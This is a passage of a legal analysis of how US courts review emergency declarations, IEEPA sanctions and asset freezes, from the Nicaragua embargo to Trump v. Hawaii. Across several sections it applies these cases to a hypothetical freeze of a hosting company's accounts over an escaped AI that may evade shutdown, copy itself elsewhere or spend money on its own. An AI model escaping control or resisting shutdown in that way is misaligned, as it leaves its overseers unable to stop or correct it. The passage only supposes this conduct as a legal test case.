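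*Spawr* is still a weaker precedent for the government than it looks. Choy was interpreting a provision that Congress had already repealed for peacetime use, and in a footnote he left open how the National Emergencies Act might affect a court's power to review a declaration. He also described what courts had "normally" done, which leaves room for exceptions.

### The Nicaragua embargo

The first of these challenges under the modern statutes came after Ronald Reagan declared on May 1, 1985, that Nicaragua's policies and actions were an unusual and extraordinary threat, and banned trade with the country. Joseph Sholkin, who owned two plastics companies in Massachusetts, had just sent ten molds to a state-owned Nicaraguan firm in return for half the profits from products made with them. A California roaster, Thanksgiving Coffee, had agreed to buy 37,500 pounds of Nicaraguan beans a month for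 three months. They sued, arguing among other things that Nicaragua did not pose the kind of threat IEEPA requires.

Judge Garrity of the federal trial court in Boston dismissed the case in 1986, holding in *Memorandum of Decision* that whether a sufficient threat existed was a political question. He asked how a court could tell whether Nicaragua posed more than an ordinary or usual threat, or resolve disputed facts about the situation there. He thought that the court lacked the resources and expertise, and that any answer would require it to make its own judgments about national security and foreign policy.

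Garrity did, however, decide the merchants' claim that the National Emergencies Act was invalid because it contained a legislative veto of the kind the Supreme Court had struck down in *Chadha*. He considered this claim reviewable because it depended on interpreting the Constitution and a statute. The merchants lost it too, because he found that the rest of the act could stand without the veto.

The merchants appealed. In *Beacon Products Corp. v. Ronald Wilson Reagan* (1987), Judge Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, did not review Garrity's ruling on the threat. He found the argument about the legislative veto moot because Congress had replaced the veto in August 1985 and Reagan had renewed the emergency under the corrected law in April 1986. He also rejected the merchants' argument about the six-monthly meetings that Congress had skipped. A federal court in New York cited Garrity's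 political-question holding in 2011 as "affirmed", according to Go Syfert's *Beacon Prods. Corp. v. Ronald Wilson Reagan*, a page that tracks later citations. The appeals court had affirmed the judgment without considering that holding, so the holding has less authority than the citation suggests.

Breyer found the veto argument moot because he treated the renewal as a new declaration of the emergency. He reasoned that the statute prescribes the same formal steps for both, and he noted that both of Reagan's messages to Congress explained the threat, as IEEPA requires. An owner could also argue from this reasoning that each annual renewal must satisfy the statute on the facts of that year. The travelers in *Wald* could not make this argument because of the grandfather clause.

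### The border wall emergency

In 2019 Donald Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion. He signed the bill and declared a national emergency the same day. The declaration let the defense secretary use section 2808, a military construction statute, to put $3.6 billion toward eleven wall projects. The administration drew about $3.1 billion more from a Defense Department counterdrug account and a Treasury forfeiture fund, under statutes that do not require an emergency.

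Two groups challenged the declaration itself in court in Washington. One, which included border residents, a tribal nation and the Rio Grande International Study Center, argued that there was plainly no emergency. The other, led by the Center for Biological Diversity, conceded that there might be one but argued that Trump had unlawfully used the declaration as a negotiating tactic. The court could have decided this second claim, which alleged pretext, without assessing conditions at the border.

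In *Rio Grande International Study Center v. Trump* (2020), Judge McFadden decided the two cases together and dismissed both claims as political questions. He wrote that the National Emergencies Act lets the president declare an emergency but offers no guidance on how to decide whether there is one. Presidents had used it to respond to repression in Burma, diamonds from Sierra Leone, Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19. He did not think a court could choose a standard without making policy on security, immigration and drugs. He reported that no court had ever reviewed the merits of such a declaration.

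The challengers replied that judges routinely interpret statutes. McFadden accepted that courts can apply legal terms even to very sensitive facts. An appeals court had been willing to decide whether Israeli soldiers were committing genocide in a Palestinian village, because genocide has a legal definition. But the same court had refused to decide whether terrorist activity threatened national security, and he thought the border claim was closer to the second question. On pretext, he held that the National Emergencies Act contains no standard for judging a president's motives, and that the exception allowing courts to examine bad faith in agency decisions does not extend to emergency declarations.

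Courts elsewhere were more willing to rule on the spending. California and other states, and separately the Sierra Club, sued in a federal court in California. Justice Department lawyers argued in their *Defs Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2019) that the declaration was a political question. Trial judge Haywood Gilliam's summary judgment ruling, *Order re MSJ* (2019), expressly offered no opinion on whether the construction plan was sound policy. On appeal, Chief Judge Thomas (2020) held that section 2808 did not authorize the eleven projects. The statute covers military construction necessary to support the armed forces in an emergency requiring their use, so the judges could apply these conditions without deciding whether the border was in crisis.

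That ruling came in October 2020, twenty months after the declaration. Earlier orders had done little to help the challengers. In 2019 the Supreme Court let the government keep spending the counterdrug money because the Sierra Club probably had no right to sue under the statute. In Texas, El Paso County persuaded a trial judge that the funding plan violated the 2019 spending law, so he did not rule on the emergency. An appeals court suspended his order because the county probably had not suffered an injury that would allow it to sue. In the Washington cases, some of the challengers' other claims survived. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* records that both sides asked for judgment on those claims in mid-2020, and that Joe Biden ordered a pause in wall spending in 2021.

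The hosting company could show injury more easily than the county or the environmental groups could, because the government would be holding the company's money. The company would still have to overcome the reasons Garrity and McFadden gave for refusing to review emergency declarations.

### Whether judges can interpret "emergency"

Both judges relied heavily on the lack of a standard. If courts instead interpreted "national emergency" as a statutory term, as Glass proposes, they would have some evidence of what it means. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to limit presidents, and Blackmun's dissent in *Wald* collects complaints from members that presidents were treating lasting conditions as emergencies. Bingham told Katz that communist competition was "a permanent situation" and therefore no emergency. This history would not settle a close case, but a judge doesn't need to define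 a word exactly to reject a claim that falls outside any reasonable meaning of it.

IEEPA gives a judge more text to apply than McFadden had, because it requires a threat that is unusual, extraordinary and wholly or substantially from abroad. The owners could also cite the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, which defines an emergency as an occasion when federal help is needed "in the determination of the President". Section 1701 of IEEPA has no such phrase about the threat, so they could argue that Congress knew how to leave the judgment to the president and did not do so there. The government would answer that Garrity considered the same IEEPA wording and still found no workable standard.

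The argument for leaving emergencies to the political branches is stronger for diplomacy and military force than for powers over private property that Congress has delegated on conditions. Markey wrote that a president has no power to regulate commerce unless Congress delegates it. The judges also assumed that Congress could step in. Markey noted that Congress could recall or limit the power at any time, and a footnote in *Wald* still listed the concurrent resolution as a check, a year after *Chadha*. A president can veto the joint resolution that replaced the concurrent resolution, so when judges defer to the political branches, the president usually decides.

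Refusing review also raises a constitutional problem. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the president an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates legislative power to him. El Paso County's *Plaintiffs Opposition and Reply* (2020) argued that if the National Emergencies Act allowed Trump's declaration, the act was unconstitutional, and that a court could decide this even if it could not review the declaration. *Yoshida* shows why this argument has some merit. Markey found an intelligible principle partly in the requirement that a president find and declare an emergency, yet he also held that no court would check whether the declaration was genuine. The Supreme Court has hardly used the doctrine to strike down a law since 1935, so owners are unlikely to win on it directly, but it does give judges a reason to treat the emergency requirement as a real limit.

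Some courts have been more willing to review emergency actions. In 2025, the US Court of International Trade rejected the political-question argument and enforced IEEPA's limits on tariffs. Canadian courts have reviewed the federal cabinet's 2022 emergency declaration and found it unreasonable.

Whether judges would be making policy by reviewing an emergency declaration depends on what the parties dispute. In most of these cases, they disagreed about how serious a known situation was or whether an old danger had passed. Cuba did have troops abroad, for example, and border crossings had risen. Deciding whether such facts amount to an emergency requires a policy judgment, but deciding whether an event happened usually does not. McFadden described the inquiry as "subjective and fact-intensive", but only its subjectivity is a reason for courts to stay out, since trial judges routinely find facts.

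The hosting company could therefore ask the court to decide only whether its own software still shuts down on command, and not whether an escaped AI would be a national emergency. The government would quote Garrity's doubts about resolving disputed facts in Nicaragua. But Garrity, a judge in Boston, had no practical way to inspect the Nicaraguan army, while a judge in this case can order the company's engineers to switch the system off in front of an expert. The demonstration would not rule out a copy running somewhere else, and the government would probably then argue that there was one.

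## Freezes and investment bans on named targets, 2001 to 2021

Judges who refuse to review whether an emergency exists will often consider whether a particular charity or company belongs on a sanctions list. The target can accept that terrorism, for instance, threatens the United States and argue only that officials named the wrong party. These disputes involve bank transfers, board members and contracts, which judges deal with every day, and usually concern an agency's decision rather than the president's. Between 2001 and 2021, four American Muslim charities and two Chinese technology companies brought such cases. Both companies won court orders within four months of their designations, but the main rulings in the charities' cases left all four charities' accounts frozen.

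### From designation to lawsuit

Twelve days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency over terrorism under IEEPA and issued Executive Order 13224. He named 27 people and groups and let the Treasury and the State Department add others. According to Judge Graber (2012) in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury*, the Treasury may designate anyone it determines is owned or controlled by a listed party, acts for such a party, gives it money or other support, or is "otherwise associated" with it.

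The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), collects the evidence in a file called the administrative record. The Treasury consults the State and Justice Departments and then freezes the target's property without warning, because a target with notice could move its money first. Nobody in the United States may then give the target donations, goods or services without a license.

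The target can ask OFAC to reconsider. It may submit evidence and request a meeting, which OFAC can refuse. OFAC must answer in writing, but its rules set no deadline. Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, asked for reconsideration in early 2005 and heard nothing until November 2007, three months after it sued.

The judge reviews the record OFAC compiled under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and normally hears no witnesses. The target might not see the whole record, because section 1702(c) of IEEPA lets officials show the judge classified evidence ex parte. Congress added that clause in October 2001 through the Patriot Act, its main antiterrorism law after the September 11 attacks.

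The same act added the power to freeze property while an investigation is pending, so the Treasury can impose all the effects of a designation before it decides that the target meets the criteria. The statute sets no time limit for the investigation and no level of suspicion that officials must reach first. The Treasury used this power against three of the four charities. It would probably use it against the hosting company too, since officials who thought an AI was spending money that afternoon would not wait to finish an investigation.

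### Global Relief and Holy Land

On December 14, 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, and agents searched its headquarters. The charity asked for an injunction. In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois read secret material that the charity's lawyers could not see and left the freeze in place. The Treasury designated the charity in October 2002, shortly before the appeal was argued. Government lawyers then said the appeal was moot because a new order had replaced the temporary freeze.

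The appeals court rejected that argument because the charity claimed that IEEPA could never reach an American corporation's property, but it then rejected the charity's claim too. Easterbrook (2002), in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, reasoned that a foreigner can have an "interest" in property without owning it. If Osama bin Laden had put his money in an Illinois trust to buy weapons for al Qaeda, he wrote, an American bank would have been the legal owner, but the president would still have needed to reach the money. Global Relief spent its funds for the benefit of people abroad, which was enough to give foreigners an interest in them.

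This reading makes it harder for the hosting company to argue that IEEPA doesn't cover its accounts. The company would have to show that no foreigner benefits from or controls the money. A judge later found a foreign interest in an Ohio charity simply because its president was a foreign national.

Easterbrook also held that the Constitution did not require a hearing before the freeze. A charity that proved the freeze invalid could seek compensation afterward. He did not decide whether Global Relief supported terrorism, but he told the trial court to resolve that question "expeditiously". A year after the freeze, no court had ruled on the accusation. When the charity went to the Supreme Court, the U.S. Department of Justice's brief, *Global Relief Fund v. Snow*, presented the dispute as one about the trial judge's discretion to refuse an injunction. The Court declined to hear the case.

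Courts did rule on the evidence against the Holy Land Foundation, which the Treasury designated on December 4, 2001, over alleged support for Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Judge Kessler of the federal trial court in Washington, who described the foundation as the country's largest Muslim charity, upheld the designation in 2002, and the appeals court affirmed her decision in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003). The appeals judges considered whether the record gave the Treasury a rational basis for its conclusion and held that the Treasury could rely on intelligence reports and hearsay, which a criminal court would often exclude. They also found it sufficient that the foundation had received notice and 31 days to respond before the Treasury renewed the designation in 2002.

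In November 2008, a Dallas jury convicted the foundation and five of its leaders of supporting Hamas, after an earlier jury had failed to agree on most of the charges. The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so the verdict is some evidence that the designation the judges had upheld under light review was not baseless. However, the verdict came almost seven years after the freeze.

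### KindHearts: a freeze without a designation

KindHearts opened in Toledo, Ohio, in January 2002, after the government had shut several Muslim charities. The charity said it asked the Treasury for guidance and adopted the department's voluntary guidelines. On February 19, 2006, OFAC froze all of KindHearts' property, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. Agents took the charity's records and computers the same day.

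KindHearts' lawyer challenged the freeze in April 2006. OFAC first acknowledged his letter in May 2007, when it announced that it had provisionally decided to designate the charity. It enclosed 35 unclassified exhibits, 20 of which did not mention KindHearts. The charity guessed at OFAC's concerns and replied with 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC misplaced. In August 2007 OFAC agreed to review its secret evidence for release, then reported no progress for 14 months. After KindHearts sued in October 2008, government lawyers said they could finish the review in 30 days.

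In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for the charity on several grounds, beginning with the Fourth Amendment. The government argued that a freeze is not a seizure because the owner keeps title to the property. Carr replied that a seizure requires only a meaningful interference with possession. Courts had already treated holding a traveler's luggage for ninety minutes as a seizure, and OFAC had kept everything KindHearts owned frozen for more than three years.

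A seizure ordinarily requires a judge's warrant based on probable cause. The government said that no court had required a warrant for a freeze in nearly a century, and cited *Dames & Moore* and *Regan v. Wald*. Carr pointed out that nobody had raised the Fourth Amendment in those cases, which concerned sanctions on foreign states. He also rejected the claim of urgency, because OFAC had investigated the charity before acting and nothing in the record suggested that KindHearts knew a freeze was coming or was about to move its money unlawfully. He accepted that a real emergency might justify freezing first and going to a judge afterward. The government could make a stronger case for this exception if it had logs of an AI emptying accounts within minutes.

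Carr also found that OFAC had denied KindHearts due process. Under the usual test, he weighed the charity's loss, the risk of a mistake and how much a fairer procedure would burden the government. KindHearts had lost all its assets and could not operate. It could not rebut the accusation without knowing which recipients of its money the government regarded as Hamas fronts, and OFAC gave no reason for taking so long to explain itself. Carr thought the released documents offered "some reason to believe" the allegations, but held that the charity was still entitled to answer them.

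Carr's third ground concerned legal fees. For more than two years OFAC refused to let KindHearts pay its lawyers from its own frozen funds, and its first lawyer resigned. A policy of June 2008 allowed $7,000 each for two lawyers in proceedings before the agency and another $7,000 each in the trial court. When the charity's new law firm asked for $46,000, OFAC approved $27,040 without explaining the figure. Carr held that the Constitution did not entitle KindHearts to the money, but that OFAC had applied its policy arbitrarily. OFAC capped fees because three other charities, Holy Land and Global Relief among them, had spent over $3 million in frozen funds on lawyers. Congress, which wanted to preserve such money for victims of terrorism, had criticized this spending.

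### What KindHearts got for winning

KindHearts wanted its money back, but in May 2010 Judge Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio left the freeze in place (*KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner*, 2010). He compared the case to civil forfeiture, in which the government may keep property it took without a proper hearing if it later shows probable cause. He gave the government a chance to show that in February 2006 it had reasonable grounds to believe KindHearts met the criteria for designation. Such a showing, even four years late, would cure the lack of a warrant. He did not decide what would happen if the government failed to make it.

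OFAC argued that the defect in its notice to KindHearts was harmless, but Carr found that the charity still did not know what it had to rebut. As a separate remedy for the defective notice, he ordered the government to disclose each legal basis for the freeze and barred it from designating KindHearts in the meantime.

The case never reached a hearing on probable cause. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen* records a settlement in January 2012. The government agreed to take KindHearts off its lists and pay $330,000 in legal fees and expenses. KindHearts agreed to dissolve but could distribute its remaining funds to humanitarian causes in line with its donors' wishes. According to the ACLU's *Government Settles Charity’s Lawsuit Over Unconstitutional Terrorism Probe*, no earlier lawsuit had led the government to delist a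 frozen organization and let it distribute its assets. The ACLU represented KindHearts and had reason to present the result as a victory. But the charity had been unable to operate for almost six years, and no court had decided whether it supported Hamas.

### Al Haramain: a violation that changed little

OFAC froze the assets of the charity Al Haramain on February 19, 2004, a day after agents had searched its office in Ashland, Oregon, in a tax and money-laundering investigation. OFAC gave no reasons for its own inquiry. Much of the later argument concerned more than $150,000 that the charity had passed in 2000 to a Saudi organization of the same name. Al Haramain said the money was for humanitarian relief in Chechnya. In September 2004 OFAC designated the charity, alleging in a press release that it had "direct links" to bin Laden and that donations for Chechen refugees had gone to fighters.

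The charity sued in August 2007. Six months later OFAC renewed the designation and finally gave its reasons. OFAC said that two designated Saudi nationals, Aqeel Al-Aqil and Soliman Al-Buthe, controlled the charity, and that the charity had supported terrorists as a branch of the Saudi organization. OFAC did not repeat the claim of direct links to bin Laden in the unredacted reasons, but it withheld much of its memorandum.

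Al-Aqil had resigned from the charity in March 2003. The trial judge found insufficient evidence that he still controlled it but upheld the designation on the other two grounds, and the appeals court agreed in September 2011. Judges can evidently test a specific factual claim in a terrorism case, but a designation can stand even if the agency is wrong about one reason, as long as another holds up.

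The appeals court also found constitutional violations. Georgetown Law's summary of the ruling, *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep’t of Treasury*, lists the holdings that OFAC could use classified information but had not given the charity adequate notice. The judges thought OFAC should have reduced the effect of the secrecy, for instance by providing an unclassified summary. They still ruled against the charity on due process, finding the errors harmless because better notice would not have changed the outcome.

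The court held that the Fourth Amendment had required OFAC to get a warrant. The Export Law Blog explains that the judges accepted the danger of "asset flight" and allowed an initial freeze without a warrant, but required OFAC to get one before making the freeze permanent. The judges sent the case back for the trial judge to decide "what judicial relief, if any, is available". Graber amended the opinion in February 2012 to say that it covered only OFAC's original designation of an American entity inside the country. The court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant when the president names the target in his own order.

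The Charity and Security Network reports that the government chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The warrant requirement is therefore binding in the western states that the appeals court covers. Trial judges in Washington, D.C., however, have held that a freeze is not a seizure, so the hosting company's rights could depend on where it sued.

### Xiaomi and Luokung

In November 2020 Donald Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over American investment in China's military. He barred Americans from buying securities of companies the Pentagon listed as "Communist Chinese military companies". A 1998 defense law defined such a company as one that was in business and was either "owned or controlled by, or affiliated with" China's army or a government ministry, or owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with the country's defense industry.

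On January 14, 2021, six days before Trump left office, the Pentagon added several companies to the list. They included Xiaomi, one of the world's largest phone makers, and Luokung, which sells digital maps and location data. The ban on buying Xiaomi's securities was due to begin on March 15. Xiaomi sued on January 29.

The Pentagon based its decision mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G mobile networks and artificial intelligence, and on a state award for entrepreneurs that its founder, Lei Jun, had received. In *Xiaomi Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras applied arbitrary-and-capricious review, which here required substantial evidence that the company met the definition. He read "affiliated" to mean effective control or common ownership, not the looser meaning the Pentagon proposed. Many consumer electronics companies work on 5G and AI, and more than 500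 entrepreneurs had won the award, so neither fact showed that the army or a ministry controlled Xiaomi.

Contreras acknowledged that courts owe the executive deference on national security. But the Pentagon had left the 1998 law unused for almost twenty years before a rush of listings at the end of Trump's term, which made him doubt that weighty security interests were at stake. He suspended the designation and the ban on March 12, six weeks after Xiaomi sued and three days before the ban would have taken effect. The Pentagon dropped the designation in May. Luokung won a similar order from the same judge on May 5, also just before its ban would have taken effect.

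Companies on later lists have found it harder to win in court. Congress replaced the 1998 definition with a broader one that also covers contributors to China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the army. In 2025 another judge of the same court upheld the listings of the laser-sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI under the new law.

### Why the companies won and the charities mostly did not

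| Target | Restriction announced | Main ruling | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Relief | December 2001 | December 2002 | Freeze continued |
| Holy Land | December 2001 | June 2003 | Designation upheld |
| KindHearts | February 2006 | August 2009 | Violations found, freeze continued |
| Al Haramain | February 2004 | September 2011 | Violations found, designation upheld |
| Xiaomi | January 2021 | March 2021 | Designation and ban suspended |
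| Luokung | January 2021 | May 2021 | Designation and ban suspended |

All six targets challenged an agency, so they could seek the ordinary review that is unavailable against a president. This helps explain why their cases went further than most challenges to emergency declarations, but it doesn't explain why the companies did better than the charities.

The legal definitions account for part of the difference. Contreras could interpret "affiliated" in terms of control and check the Pentagon's evidence against that definition. The terrorism order covers any "support" for a listed group, including humanitarian aid through an organization that the group controls, and the Treasury does not have to prove that the donor knew who controlled it. A charity that runs a real clinic could therefore still meet the criteria. For an AI freeze power, "an AI system that its operator cannot shut down" would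 be easier for a judge to check against evidence than "an account associated with an AI threat".

The government also defended Xiaomi's designation on an unclassified record, so the company's lawyers could answer every piece of evidence, and the judge had no classified evidence that might fill gaps in the record. On Evans's scale, a measure to keep American capital from a rival's military warrants substantial deference, but the case for deference is weaker when the government relies on public facts, as it did here.

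Access to money also affected how easily each target could sue. The investment ban did not freeze Xiaomi's bank accounts, so a company with billions of dollars in revenue could hire a leading law firm and sue within fifteen days. KindHearts needed OFAC's permission to pay its lawyers in its suit against OFAC. The hosting company would face the same restriction as KindHearts, and it might also have trouble paying the engineers who could testify that its software was under control.

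The timing of the restrictions probably made the biggest difference to interim relief. Contreras could preserve the status quo by blocking a ban that had not started, and the government could impose it later if it won. In the charity cases, as with Iran's assets in 1981, money that a judge released might have been impossible to recover. Easterbrook worried that the money might fund violence, whereas the danger in Xiaomi's case was that Americans might buy the company's shares for a few more months. In an AI freeze, the evidence might be as easy to check as in Xiaomi's case, but the judge might still fear releasing the money, as in the charity cases.

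### Evidence that the government cannot safely disclose

The evidence in the charity cases may have been stronger than the evidence against Xiaomi. Terrorism investigations often depend on informants, intercepted calls and reports from foreign intelligence services, and details of who delivered money to whom may identify the person who reported it. Easterbrook wrote that the Constitution would be a "suicide pact" if the government could cut off enemies' money only by revealing information that might get people killed. Courts already read secret evidence ex parte in some criminal and public-records cases, and he saw no reason to forbid it here.

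But a judge who hears from only one party can easily miss a mistake. A bank record may look damning until the account holder explains that it concerns someone with a similar name. In his 2010 ruling, Carr quoted an appeals court that had compared such a defendant to Joseph K., who never learns the charge against him in Kafka's *The Trial*.

Carr proposed a procedure that would protect the source and still let the charity respond. He would meet privately with the government to identify the secret evidence KindHearts needed for its response. The government would then declassify or summarize that evidence. If that was impossible, the charity's lawyers would obtain security clearances, read the documents without telling their client what was in them, and respond at a closed hearing. Britain's courts use special advocates for a similar purpose.

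A summary vague enough to protect an informant may be too vague to answer, and a lawyer who cannot discuss a document with the client may miss an innocent explanation. But the KindHearts file suggests that OFAC sometimes kept information secret when safety did not require it. In March 2009, three years after freezing the charity's money, OFAC declassified one of its reasons in response to the charity's final brief. It may have been able to release that reason safely much earlier.

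## Trump v. Hawaii and how courts treat a false official reason

The charities and Chinese companies mostly argued that officials had made a mistake. A more serious accusation is that the official reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about pretext. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, although President Trump had publicly called for keeping Muslims out. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected a cabinet secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Both votes were 5–4, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions.

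### From campaign promise to proclamation

As a candidate in December 2015, Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". A week after taking office in January 2017, he suspended entry from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days and ordered a review of the information that foreign governments shared about their citizens. Courts blocked that order. He issued a narrower one in March, and courts blocked that too until the Supreme Court let part of it take effect.

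The Department of Homeland Security carried out the review with the State Department and intelligence agencies, assessing whether each country issued reliable travel documents, shared records of crime and suspected terrorism, and might be a haven for terrorists. The agencies found 16 countries deficient. After 50 days of diplomacy, the acting secretary of homeland security concluded that eight remained deficient. She recommended exempting Iraq, one of the eight, because it was helping to fight the Islamic State, and adding Somalia, which generally shared enough information but had a significant terrorist presence. On September 24, 2017, Trump issued a proclamation restricting entry from the eight countries on her final list. Six had Muslim majorities, and the other two were North Korea and Venezuela.

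The State of Hawaii, three people with relatives abroad and a Muslim association sued. A trial judge blocked the restrictions, but the Supreme Court let them take full effect during the appeal. The justices ruled in June 2018, nine months after the proclamation.

### What the president had to "find"

Trump relied mainly on section 1182(f) of the immigration code. It lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners, for as long as he deems necessary, "whenever the President finds" that their entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". Roberts wrote that the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause". It required only this finding, which Trump had made after a worldwide review.

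The challengers replied that Trump's reasons were weak because nationality alone does not make someone dangerous, and because it made little sense to keep admitting many of these travelers on temporary visas if officials could not vet them. Roberts cited *Webster v. Doe*, the case of the fired CIA employee, in doubting that the statute required the president to explain a finding in enough detail for a court to review it. He did not decide the point, but assumed that some review was proper and held that Trump's explanation would pass it. The proclamation ran to 12 pages, more than any earlier order under the provision. Bill Clinton had used one sentence to bar members of Sudan's government and armed forces in 1996.

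The Court therefore left open whether judges may review a presidential finding, although Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that section 1182(f) contains no limits that a court can enforce. Government lawyers can still cite the decision to argue for very light review. It helps them more when a statute calls for a judgment that no document could prove false, such as whether someone's entry would harm the national interest. It helps them less when engineers can test the finding, such as whether an AI system still shuts down on command. Even so, a legislature that copied "whenever the President finds" into an AI freeze power would encourage judges to ask only whether the president had made the finding and given some account of it.

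The agency review also helped the government considerably. A president who freezes accounts the same day he hears of an escape would have no comparable review to show a court, though he would surely argue that he had to act quickly.

### Evidence of another motive

The challengers' constitutional claim rested on the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids the government from favoring or disfavoring a religion. They said the security rationale was a pretext for excluding Muslims and cited Trump's words as proof. His call for a "shutdown" stayed on his campaign website until May 2017. He had said that "Islam hates us". An adviser recalled on television that Trump had first called the policy a "Muslim ban" and asked for a commission to show him "the right way to do it legally". Shortly before the proclamation, Trump complained that making the ban tougher and more specific would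 "stupidly" not be politically correct.

Roberts could have refused to consider any of this under *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which upheld the exclusion of a Belgian Marxist whom professors had invited to speak at Stanford. The Court held in that case that judges would not look behind a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping a foreigner out. Roberts wrote that this test would end the case. But the government's lawyer had suggested at oral argument that the Court might look further, so Roberts assumed that rational-basis review applied.

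That let the justices consider the statements, but those statements could have little effect on the outcome. The Court would uphold the policy if it could reasonably be understood to rest on some lawful justification, whatever else had motivated it. Roberts easily concluded that it could. The proclamation did not mention religion. Congress or earlier administrations had already identified the Muslim-majority countries then on the list as security risks, and together those countries had only 8% of the world's Muslims. The government had removed Iraq, Sudan and Chad from successive versions of the list. The proclamation also provided for exceptions and individual waivers. In Roberts's view, any other president could have taken the same action.

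Policies rarely fail this test. Roberts's examples of failures included a city that required a special permit for a home for intellectually disabled people but not for a fraternity house, and could offer no reason beyond prejudice. Suppose officials froze the hosting company's accounts because its owner had criticized the president, but also had a report of strange traffic from its servers. A judge applying the travel-ban test could read the officials' angry messages and still uphold the freeze.

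The company would argue that the test does not apply. Roberts relied heavily on the government's special control over the admission of foreigners, who have no constitutional right to enter. The owners of a frozen account are claiming their own property, which the Fifth Amendment protects.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, added that officials must obey the Constitution even where judges cannot correct them. In those cases, a person harmed by officials who violate it has no remedy in court.

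### What the dissenters would have examined

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, wanted to test the stated reason against officials' conduct. If the ban was about security, consular officers should have been granting waivers to people who posed no threat. They approved two of 6,555 eligible applicants in the first month. The government said the total had risen to 430 after four months, which Breyer still thought tiny. A consular official had sworn in another case that the waiver process was "window dressing". Breyer acknowledged that no court had tested this evidence and wanted to send the case back for a court to do so. If he had to decide without sending it back, he would have set the proclamation aside. Roberts answered that the figures were selective and that, even if rational-basis review allowed such an inquiry, they would not change the result.

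Breyer's method would suit an AI freeze because it does not require a judge to know what officials were thinking. Officials who believed that a dangerous system was running on the company's servers would try to disconnect them. If they froze the payroll account but left the servers running for a week, a judge could reasonably doubt their explanation.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought a reasonable observer who knew the policy's history would plainly see it as hostility to Muslims, and that a review ordered by the same president could not remove the taint. She wrote, "Deference is different from unquestioning acceptance." The government had refused to disclose the review's report, which was only 17 pages long. Former national security officials from both parties had told the Court that the ban damaged American security.

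Roberts replied that a page count is a poor measure of a report's substance, and that judges should not replace the executive's predictions with their own. He was right about the page count, but the challengers could not answer a report they had never seen, and the majority gave the government credit for a review whose quality nobody outside the government could check.

Sotomayor also compared the ruling to *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Court accepted the army's reasons for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Roberts rejected the comparison but said *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". A federal judge had vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, almost forty years after the Supreme Court upheld it, once evidence emerged that the government had misled the courts about the military necessity of the removal.

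### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was an American citizen. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, Ross had overruled the unanimous advice of experts at the Census Bureau. Government experts predicted that the question would deter many immigrants from responding and that the census would miss about 6.5 million people.

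New York and other states and cities sued. Judge Jesse Furman authorized depositions of senior officials, held a trial and ruled against Ross in January 2019.

At the Supreme Court, Roberts held with four conservative colleagues that the evidence before Ross could support a decision to add the question. He then held with the four liberal justices that Ross's stated reason seemed "contrived". Internal documents and testimony indicated that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, before anyone mentioned voting rights. His staff looked for another agency that would request the data, and Ross eventually approached the attorney general himself. Roberts concluded that the evidence did not match Ross's explanation. He wrote that judges owed Ross deference but were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

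Roberts reasoned that agencies must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine the explanations, which is pointless if they are invented. Justice Samuel Alito objected, in a passage quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". Officials often have several motives, and lawyers could probably find an email suggesting an unstated one behind most controversial decisions. Roberts partly met this concern by accepting that an agency may also have unstated political reasons, but Ross lost because the only reason he gave appeared to be made up.

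The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, which could try again with a genuine reason. But the ruling came on June 27, and SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, reported that day that the government had said it needed to finalize the census form by the end of the month. The administration gave up on the citizenship question in July. Sending the decision back worked because delay hurt the government, but in a freeze it hurts the owner, whose money may stay frozen while the agency writes a better explanation.

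### Why the two cases came out differently

Ross would probably have won under the travel-ban test, since five justices thought a reasonable official could have made his choice. He lost because he ran an agency, and under arbitrary-and-capricious review courts can set aside an agency's decision solely because its stated reason was contrived. That review does not apply to presidents, so Hawaii had to prove that Trump's hidden motive was unconstitutional, not just that his stated reason was false.

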